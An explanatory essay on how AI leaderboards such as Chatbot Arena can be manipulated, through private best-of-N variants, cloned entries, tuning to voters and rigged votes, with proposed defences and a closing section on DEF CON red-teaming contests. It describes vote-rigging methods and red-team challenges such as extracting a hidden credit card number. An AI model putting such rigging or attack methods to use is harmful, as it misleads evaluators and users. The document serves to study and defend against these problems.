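
Rising standards can still affect ratings if "both are bad" counts as a tie. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5% of decisive votes, which was the average in 2024. If the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 70% to 56%, roughly the change over those months, the stronger model's expected score falls from 61.6% to 59.2%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 82 rating points to 65, even though voters who pick a winner choose the stronger model just as often.

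The drift was similar across models, so it can be corrected. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

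## Can developers climb a leaderboard without a better model?

Chance errors matter more when a developer can see its results before deciding which to publish. On Arena, a developer may test several variants in private and release only the one that scores best. It may also enter copies of one model and hope that one scores higher by chance, or train a model on arena conversations to write what voters like. Any of these can improve a developer's best rank without making its model better at anything outside the arena.

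In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in April 2025 that Chatbot Arena let a few large companies do the first two on a scale that others could not match. They used data on about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Much of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and began asking questions after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. LMArena, which runs the site, answered the charges one by one in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

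### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a developer privately enters 27 variants of a model, all with a true rating of 1,400, and publishes only the highest score. After about 4,800 votes each, the standard error of every rating is 5 points, by the formula 347/√N. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 27 is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the published rating is about 1,410. The extra 10 points are due to luck, and they would move the model up about three places where neighbouring models are 3 points apart.

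The same calculation for other numbers of variants and votes gives these average gains, in rating points:

| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Going from 27 variants to 50 adds little to the gain, while collecting more votes steadily reduces it. The gain disappears if new voters judge the winning variant, because its expected score is then 1,400 again.

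In practice, variants usually differ in strength, and part of the gain is then real. Suppose the true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise still has a standard deviation of 5. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points, so the highest of 27 is on average about 22 points above the mean. The fraction of that lead that is real is 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80%. The selected variant is therefore about 18 points stronger than the average one, and its published score overstates its strength by 4 or 5 points.

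Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the same distinction and argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable as long as "best" means "most popular with voters". If the variants differ mainly in tone or length, the 18 points reflect a real gain in popularity but none in ability. Choosing the best of several variants also distorts comparisons with rivals, because a developer that tests only one publishes an average member of its model family. In a simulation by Singh's team, a weaker family overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose its best variant.

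Some selection effect remains even when nobody tests privately, because readers pick out the top score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks with 173 competing models. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the models on those, and calculated how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. Scaled to the size of the full benchmark, the average excess was 0.9 percentage points. Subtracting it lowers the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

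### What Meta and others tested in private

To look for private variants, Singh's team collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025. They found 10 variants from Google, one from the start-up Reka, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the arena's leaderboard for images. Private testing was a large part of the site's work by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

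The researchers inferred that only certain companies knew they could do this. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had submitted none before then, and it entered four of the nine as part of the study, so the count is weak evidence of who knew about the option earlier.

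The two sides also disagreed widely about how much private testing helps. The paper's simulation drew variants from a family with an average rating of 1,200. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the result depends entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the ratings. The objection is sound, because doubling the spread of true ratings from 10 points to 20 in the example above nearly doubles the winner's lead over the average variant, and the simulation does not show which spread is realistic.

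Arena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The table above gives 14 for that case, or about 12 after allowing for ties, so Arena's figure is credible. But it includes only the gain from luck and leaves out the gain from choosing among variants that voters like to different degrees, which is probably the main reason a company tests so many.

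The Cohere researchers tried a small version themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer that tests privately can benefit from ordinary noise. Margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. A developer that could publish only the higher score would have ranked above those four models without improving its own.

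The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Two equal models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version.

### Training on what voters ask

An advantage gained by luck shrinks as new votes arrive, but a model trained to match voters' tastes keeps its lead. Arena conversations are useful for this training because users repeat many prompts. In the traffic that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

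Developers had uneven access to that material. Singh's team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. Companies that serve a model through their own software see every prompt it receives, but a developer whose model runs on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Private variants give a developer still more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

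An early version of these figures put the share of open models at 8.8%. Arena disputed this and gave their share as 40.9%. The lower figure left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The published paper counts them separately, and its two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so little of the disagreement remains. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users enjoy the site more that way. This policy favours engagement and gives the most data to the companies already at the top.

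To measure the effect of training on arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their training sets, and the training was otherwise identical. Each copy answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a fixed test that Arena's founders built from difficult user prompts. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size.

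| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, an increase of about 26 percentage points. The 112% gain that the paper reports is the relative increase. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly.

Arena replied that this experiment was not run on Arena. It used Arena-Hard, which has a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes, so a gain there does not establish a gain in the live ranking. The researchers had justified using Arena-Hard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena, but that correlation describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. The evidence that the gain is narrow is also weak, because training on real conversations might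 well make a model a better conversational assistant without helping it on multiple-choice questions. The experiment does show that arena data are very useful for training a model to answer arena-like prompts to an AI judge's satisfaction, but it is still unknown how many rating points the data would add with human voters.

Arena also defended the practice in principle. The Decoder quotes its operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help developers suit the preferences of millions of people. That is a fair point for readers who want a pleasant chat assistant, but it doesn't help those who use the ranking to judge ability. A model can rise by learning what voters reward, including the bold text and confident detail that earlier studies associated with winning.

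### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of tuning prompted Arena's statement about Meta in April 2025. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick advertised an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to Willison's *Llama 4*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that this version ranked second. The downloadable version was a different model, and it came 32nd when Arena tested it a few days later.

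Luck cannot explain a difference of 30 places. If 27 equally good variants received 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one would be overrated by about 22 points, and in the sample ranking from 2025 the tenth model was already 63 points behind the first. Voters evidently liked the experimental version much more. Arena published over 2,000 of its battles so that people could see why, and The Decoder describes its answers as detailed and well structured, with clear formatting. Yet style control lowered it only from second to fifth. Either voters mostly liked qualities that length and markdown counts do not capture, such as tone, or the adjustment was too small for a model tuned this heavily.

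The released Maverick was a respectable model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models on its capability index at the time. Meta had also used the word "experimental", so an attentive reader could have known that the ranked model was not the released one. Most readers would still have assumed that the model they could download had come second. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview reported in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

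### What Arena has changed

Arena now has a rule to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer can have a model ranked up to two weeks before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's policy of April 2026 still let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, for a public model under test, but by October Arena had removed the sentence allowing this.

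Arena promised in 2025 to label a model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the developer had privately tested more than 10 variants at once. The October 2026 policy covers any privately tested model, labelling its score "preliminary", but requires only "enough" fresh votes and gives no number. It also does not specify whether the private votes stay in the rating afterwards, which greatly affects the score's accuracy. For example, if a developer privately tests 27 equally strong variants with 2,000 votes each, the top scorer looks about 16 points too strong. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones reduces that error to about 8 points, while discarding the old votes removes it.

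Singh's team had made five recommendations, including one about retired models. The team found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on the prompts users sent while it was active, and this can distort other models' ratings too. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's October 2026 policy.

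| Recommendation | Policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score, with no withdrawals | Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their ratings are | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for ranking quality and user experience |
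| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has therefore accepted the demand for a list and rejected the two demands that would have restricted private testing, a service its paying customers use. Arena reweights votes, which corrects the ratings of models that appear more often, but the developers of those models still keep the extra data.

### Entering the same model twice

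A developer could also enter copies of a model publicly. A rule about fresh votes would not prevent this, because every copy collects its own votes. Hays and colleagues call the benefit a "lottery ticket" effect. Suppose ten developers have equally good models and enter one each. Each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, it holds five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%. With n developers and k copies from one of them, that developer's chance is k / (k + n − 1).

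The new entries also change the other models' opponents, which can help or hurt the original model. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect is small with enough models and votes, so a developer with a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning gains from adding a copy. Their proof assumes that voters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the weakness comes from the limited number of votes, and more careful voting would not remove it.

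For a more realistic estimate, the researchers took Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths, simulated votes, and added up to five copies of each model in turn. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models and many models with similar ratings. They were smaller on the main text leaderboard, and the strongest models gained almost nothing. The researchers estimated what developers could gain and did not accuse any of them of adding copies. Copies can also help a different model. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted another by up to 15 places.

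Banning copies would be hard to enforce, since a developer can alter a model slightly and call it new. Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that works without detecting them. Every developer submits a ranking of its own models, and the site then corrects the scores:

corrected score of a model = the lowest score among that model and all the models its developer ranked above it

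Suppose a developer enters two copies of one model and must rank them before the votes come in. It ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1,490 and copy 2 scores 1,510, the site lowers copy 2 to 1,490. If the scores are reversed, both stand because they match the developer's ranking. Either way, the developer's top score is the one copy 1 received, so the second copy no longer gives the developer another chance at a higher score.

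In the simulations, copies gained almost nothing under this rule. Even without copies, the rule brought the rankings closer to the true order, because developers' knowledge of their own models corrected some of the noise. This benefit held when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models and disappeared only when the mistakes were very large.

Developers might not rank their models honestly, though. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly stronger than its open one, but the company cares most about winning among open models. If it honestly ranked the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open one too, so the company would do better to rank the open model first. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but the same two models may then sometimes appear in different orders on different leaderboards.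 Another variant ignores the developer's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models.

The rule is also harder to apply on a live site because models arrive one at a time. A developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another copy and rank it above the first, repeating this until one did well. The rule would need some protection against late changes to the rankings. Arena's October policy does not ask developers to rank their models.

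### Why tuning does not settle down

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) used game theory to test the idea that if every developer tunes its models equally, the effects cancel and the best model still wins. They studied benchmarks with a fixed scoring method. In the game, each developer knows the true quality of all the models and chooses how much effort to put into training for the benchmark. Its payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that effort. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own.

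The only possible equilibrium is one where no developer tunes, and the ranking is then correct. It exists only if, for every developer, overtaking the model just above takes at least as much effort as the higher place is worth. Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, and overtaking takes little effort. If neither developer tunes, B's developer can take the lead by tuning a little. A's developer then tunes enough to win it back. B's developer stops because its effort is now wasted. A's developer then has no reason to continue either, and B can overtake again. The order at any moment therefore depends partly on who tuned last.

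By this reasoning, developers are most tempted to tune when competition is close and the rewards for first place are large. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that the top of the arena has become more crowded. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their rivals, while keeping some of their own strengths. This could reflect healthy competition or tuning to each category's voters, because either would raise arena ratings.

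Chen, Zhang and Hardt study a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the organisers train every model on the same data for the benchmark before testing it. Extra training brings diminishing gains, so a developer that has already prepared its model gains little, and one that has not catches up. The researchers estimated the effect with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Without the common training, 18 extra training steps were enough for one model to overtake the next. After every model had been trained for 3,000 steps, a model would have needed at least 384,668 extra steps to change the order.

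That last number is extrapolated from curves fitted to one family of models, and the researchers used size as a stand-in for quality. The method would also be hard to use on an arena, because there is no agreed training set and the organisers cannot freely retrain the closed models near the top. A weaker version would be to give every developer the same arena data. This would reduce the advantage of companies that now see the most prompts, but it would also make it easier for all developers to tune their models to voters' tastes.

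## How easily can a public vote be rigged?

Unlike a developer that tunes a model or enters several variants, someone who casts dishonest votes doesn't have to win over real voters. On Arena, little stops a visitor from favouring a particular model except that the models' names are hidden. In simulations on old votes, researchers have used dishonest votes to move models many places in the rankings, but nobody has publicly confirmed a successful case on the live site.

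### Why hidden names give little protection

Models differ recognisably in how much they write, which words they use most and how they begin an answer. Arena voters choose the prompt, so they can ask questions that bring out these differences. They can usually also query the same models by name elsewhere.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of Arena's founders, measured how reliably a model can be identified from its answers in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers based only on which words appeared and how often. With the most revealing prompts, the classifiers separated a target model's answers from other models' answers with more than 95% accuracy for most targets. Using only the length of the answers gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for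 guessing. Asking a model to name itself also worked well, but Arena discards votes when an answer mentions a model's name.

In that test, half the answers came from the target model, but on a live board its answers would be much rarer. If 129 models appeared equally often, about 8 of every 1,000 answers would come from the target. A classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would catch nearly all 8, but it would also flag about 50 answers from other models. The mistaken votes would mostly add noise, which would slow the attack but not stop it.

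Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, so every vote gives anyone trying to recognise the models more labelled examples. The security company Castle informally tried to recognise them for *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*. After a series of similar prompts, its tester noticed that Google's and Anthropic's models tended to open and structure their answers differently.

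### Why votes between other models count

The obvious attack is to vote for the target model whenever it appears, but this is slow. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 dishonest votes. The attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them, because the model appeared in only about 1.5% of battles.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also use battles in which the target model doesn't appear. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the ratings together, so a vote between any two models can slightly change the position of a third. The researchers started from 1.7 million real votes on 129 models and added 20,000 simulated ones. Voting only in the target's battles raised it by about 4 places on average, while voting strategically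 in every battle raised it by about 10. The target still rose 5 or 6 places when it never appeared in the attacker's battles. The targets were mostly obscure models, starting at about 92nd on average, so their gains would have attracted little attention.

*Leaderboard Hacking*, by Eve Fleisig and colleagues, traces this weakness to the Borda count, an election rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates. A candidate gets one point for every rival a voter ranks below it, so its total is the number of one-to-one comparisons it wins across all voters. If every pair of models battles equally often, Bradley-Terry ratings also order the models by total wins, so the two methods produce the same ranking. A well-known flaw of the Borda count is that the order of two candidates can depend on how each does against a third.

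Suppose three models fight 100 battles per pair. B beats A by 53 to 47 and beats C by 70 to 30, while A beats C by 74 to 26. B has 123 wins in total and A has 121, so B ranks first. Any of three small changes would put A ahead:

| Change | A's wins | B's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 123 |
| Three voters who preferred B to C vote for C | 121 | 120 |
| Somebody enters an exact copy of C | 195 | 193 |
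| Ten of the A–B prompts are in a language where A wins 90% of the time | 125 | 119 |

Dishonest votes for C are strategic voting. They leave A's own record unchanged, and B still beats A in direct battles. Entering the copy is strategic nomination. It helps A because A beats C more often than B does. The clones that Hays and colleagues studied work differently, by giving a developer more chances of a lucky score. In strategic prompting, people can vote honestly and still change the result by choosing questions that suit A.

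Real elections have the same problem. Fleisig and colleagues cite research showing that strategic voting and strategic nomination have both worked in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, which uses a variant that gives much less weight to lower places.

### What the simulations found

Fleisig and colleagues tested all three strategies on a public Arena dataset of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. They limited strategic voting and prompting to 10,000 added votes, or about 10% of the data, and strategic nomination to ten copies of one model. They tried one strategic voting method that recalculated the ratings to find the most helpful vote in each battle, and another that followed a fixed rule without recalculating them.

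| Strategy | Largest gain | How common large gains were |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with ratings recalculated | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 places |
| Voting by a fixed rule | 15 places | 21 models rose more than 10 places |
| Inserted models | 15 places | Gains were usually 1 to 7 places |
| Skewed prompts | 15 places | Some models moved after only 500 added prompts |
| Inserted models and skewed prompts | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

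The fixed rule was more effective near the top, moving 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. Smaller gains took far fewer votes, with less than 2% of the votes enough for a rise of two or three places. The 45-place rise is extreme, since most models gained ten places or fewer from the same combination.

Models with many close rivals just above them were among the easiest to move up the ranking, because a few rating points can lift them past several others. A rise of 15 places can therefore reflect only a small change in rating, but it still matters if readers treat rank as a measure of quality.

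The figures for inserted models and skewed prompts are probably too high. The dataset averages about 70 votes per pair of models, so many of the recorded win rates are several percentage points too high or too low by chance. The researchers searched for the model whose copies would help the target most, then gave each copy the original's results. This repeated any lucky wins by the target up to ten times. A real copy would collect new votes, and the target would not have the same luck each time.

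Luck may also have inflated some of the gains in the prompting test. The researchers chose the language in which each target model ranked highest, even if it had as few as 20 battles, and added copies of the existing results. One model rose from 33rd to 18th through Hungarian prompts and another from 46th to 32nd through Scots. Gains tended to be larger when the chosen language had fewer battles, as one would expect if luck played a part. Sorting prompts by broad traits, such as creativity or mathematics, still produced gains of up to 14 places. Those groups are probably larger than the language groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

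### From old data to the live board

The main results also assume that the attacker can identify the models. When Fleisig and colleagues tested this on ten models, their most confident guesses were right more than 80% of the time for most open models, but about 40% to 50% for OpenAI's closed ones. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time. But attackers don't always need to identify the models. Strategic prompting doesn't require it, and in the simulations by Min and colleagues, targets still rose 4 to 6 places when the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles.

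Leaderboards with more votes are harder to rig. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed to raise a model by a given number of places grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the 2% that raised a model two or three places in the simulation would be about 100,000 votes. The code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the test data, which makes them more vulnerable.

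How hard it is to raise a model's rating by voting for it directly depends more on how many votes the model already has than on the board's total. After N evenly matched battles, one extra win raises a rating by about 347/N points. A new model with 3,000 votes would need about 26 extra wins to gain 3 points, or roughly one place. A model with 70,000 votes would need about 600. If that model appeared in 1.5% of battles, an attacker would have to submit about 40,000 prompts to get those wins.

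The new model's margin of error would be about ±12 points, so a reader who noticed it would not take a 3-point rise seriously. With the established model's margin of less than ±3 points, the same rise could look like a real difference, because confidence intervals account for chance but not for dishonest votes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues developed a general method for finding the changes that would affect a ranking most. They applied it to the 57,477-vote Chatbot Arena dataset, in which the top two models were almost tied. Reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to change which model ranked first. An outsider can only add votes, so nine is the number that matters for rigging.

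Thirty random changes left the overall order nearly the same, so a few careless voters are not a serious threat to a ranking. In another test, adding two well-chosen votes was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place. It took 26 to move the lower model so far ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. On MT-bench, the small test with expert judges, adding votes, up to 5% of the data, never changed the leader.

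An attacker can also use the same method to plan an attack. It promoted or demoted chosen models with about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for a method based on the work of Min and colleagues.

### How well the defences work

**Login and bot checks.** When Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024, Arena already limited how fast people could vote, used Cloudflare's bot protection and looked for malicious users. It then began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. These measures work best against attacks that need tens of thousands of prompts. They are less effective against a few hundred votes spread over many real people, who can all log in and pass the test. A compulsory login would also deter some honest visitors, which would give each dishonest vote more weight.

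**Detecting suspicious voters.** Min and colleagues tested a rule that temporarily ignored anyone who made the same choice many times in a row. It removed about 80% of the gain for an attacker who skipped every battle that didn't include the target model. A broader test, which compared each person's votes with the normal pattern, also caught some strategic voting at first. But an attacker who mixed in ordinary votes escaped detection about 80% of the time and lost less than 15% of the gain.

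They also tried discarding unlikely results, regardless of who cast the votes. The strictest version ignored any loss by a model with more than a 70% expected chance of winning. Target models still rose 6 or 7 places. This filter would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. If a model truly wins 75% of its battles against a rival, the filter would discard all its losses to that rival and make it appear unbeatable.

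Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and stopping visitors from viewing many battles without voting. Both measures seem sensible, although the first could flag a visitor who sincerely prefers one model's style. It is also hard to apply when a group divides the rigging among its members, or when they rig only some of their votes.

**Equal weighting of prompt groups.** An arena could sort prompts by language or subject and give each group the same weight, so that a flood of Hungarian prompts would affect only the Hungarian share of the score. Fleisig and colleagues propose this and a more elaborate formula that reduces the effect of many similar prompts, but they did not test either one.

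Simply weighting all languages equally could make the problem worse. The dataset has about 40 languages, so each would count for 2.5% of the score. In a language with 20 battles, each vote would have about 125 times as much weight as it does now, and a few people could shift the overall ranking. The arena would have to merge small language groups or limit their weight. The score would also no longer reflect what visitors usually ask.

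**Harmonic weighting.** This defence against inserted models borrows from the system used in Nauru, where a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second gets 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Fleisig and colleagues adapted it by ranking the models on their head-to-head results and giving more weight to wins by highly ranked ones. For the model in place r,

weight of a win = (1 − β) + β / r

When β is 0, every win counts equally, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking. When β is 0.75, a win by the first-placed model counts as 1, and a win by the tenth-placed model counts as 0.325. The table shows how much a target could gain from inserted models at each setting. The last column is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the new and old rankings have the same order.

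| β | Largest gain | Average of the models' best gains | Agreement with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

The researchers preferred a setting of 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain. A setting of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it lowered both the largest and average gains and changed the original order less. Full harmonic weighting made the average gain much larger.

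The weights also make the ratings harder to interpret. If the top two models had split their battles against each other evenly, a β of 0.75 would make the leader's win rate appear to be 62%. The researchers tested this defence only against inserted models, so its effect on strategic voting and prompting is unknown.

Arena's entry rules already make insertion difficult. Arena decides which models to add and collects at least 1,000 votes on a public model before listing it. Someone who wanted to enter ten copies of a model would have to get all of them accepted, and a reviewer might well notice that they were nearly identical.

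Publishing votes helps outsiders check a ranking, but it also helps attackers decide how to vote. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the site has since replaced, promised to publish every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025 so that anyone could reproduce the results. In the most realistic simulation by Min and colleagues, attackers with the full voting history raised their targets by about 5 places on average, compared with 3 for attackers who could see only the published ratings.

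### Has anyone done it?

In January 2025, Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. All the studies above used simulated votes, partly because the researchers did not want to corrupt the real ranking. Meta's Llama 4 entry was different because real voters preferred the version they saw.

An anonymous internet user has claimed to have made thousands of dollars by betting on Arena's ranking and casting votes to change it. The site's operators replied that their defences would defeat such an attack, but it is unclear whether those votes counted.

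The claim is at least plausible, because people can now bet on the leaderboard. According to DeFi Rate, the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket will settle markets using Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December 2026, with style control turned off. If models share a rank, Polymarket will use their unrounded ratings to break the tie, so a difference far too small to matter to a user could decide who gets paid. A bettor could profit from rigging the vote without any connection to an AI company, and the false votes would only have to stay in the count until the betting site checks the result.

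Castle describes a similar case in music. In June 2026, a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart, and Kalshi paid out to people who had bet on it. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has shown that the streams and the bets were connected. Castle sells bot protection, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it acknowledges that the 2025 studies do not show what rigging Arena would cost today.

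The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that rigging has never happened. A careful campaign might move a model's score by just a few points, and scores also move that much by chance. Outsiders cannot always tell whether the same people cast the votes behind a rise, because some of Arena's public data do not identify voters.

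## What does a public red-teaming event measure?

The organisers of a public red-teaming event count participants' successful attempts to beat the system, whereas in an arena such attempts spoil the measurement. Companies, governments and journalists use those counts to find weaknesses, estimate how often a model fails, and rank models by safety.

One verified successful attack is enough to show that a model has a weakness. Estimating its failure rate also requires counting the unsuccessful attempts and knowing what the attempts represent, such as ordinary users' requests or a determined criminal's efforts. A fair ranking also requires that every model face the same tasks and attackers of equal skill and effort. A crowd that is free to choose its targets and stop at any time is good at finding weaknesses, but that freedom makes failure rates and rankings much harder to interpret.

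### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

The best-known early event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release, describes how it worked. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops. In each 50-minute turn, a participant could attempt up to 21 challenges on models from eight developers. The challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong or invent a place. Judges awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

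Participants found many kinds of weaknesses. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, an 11-year-old described getting detailed directions to a volcano that does not exist. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student whose first language is German, found that models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts organisation in Tulsa, asked about an early Oklahoma politician, which few test authors outside the state would have thought to do. The model gave a flowery answer that left out the man's part in passing racist segregation laws.

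Points went to people who completed many challenges, and persistence helped. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023), he entered five times and got two of the four winning scores. A security researcher with 20 years of experience in hacking contests told CyberScoop that he struggled, and another participant compared the work to a con rather than a hack. The leaderboard therefore reflected skill at talking models into mistakes and time spent in the queue.

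The event's failure rate depends on whether one divides by conversations or by submissions. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides, lists 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and judges accepted 2,702. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported a success rate of 15.5%, which is the share of all conversations. The share of submissions is 42.3%, although the slides print 45.39%. ITPro Today gave rates for some challenges, from 76% of submissions for faulty mathematics to 20% for excusing human rights violations, but mistook the 2,702 accepted submissions for the total.

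A model's overall failure rate also depends on which challenges people attempted. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number and 529 about human rights. Suppose two models each fail on 76% of mathematics submissions and 20% of human rights submissions. If participants split their submissions to one model evenly between the two topics, its overall failure rate is 48%. If three quarters of the submissions to the other model concern mathematics, its rate is 62%.

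The organisers did not publish a ranking of the models. Their transparency report, reprinted in part in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), explains that the data did not label answers by company and that the systems were not equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others a model with extra layers of protection, so a comparison would have measured what each company chose to bring. CyberScoop also expected the organisers' agreements with the companies to rule out comparisons. Sven Cattell, one of the organisers, called those agreements "more constraining than I'd like". The White House had to help persuade the companies to take part.

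Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, ask whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet" or "security theater", and argue that its meaning and its place in regulation remain unclear. A public event can still be worth holding for other reasons. Research by Data & Society, summarised by the MacArthur Foundation, found that red-teaming can teach people about the limits of AI tools. The 2023 organisers brought in 220 students from 18 states, and teaching them did not require a precise failure rate.

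### A contest against the documentation

A year later, DEF CON held a very different event, which *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes from the judges' side. The only target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a second model, WildGuard, to filter harmful requests and answers. The 495 participants had to find flaws, meaning unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and scope stated in the model card, which describes what the model should do and how well it does it.

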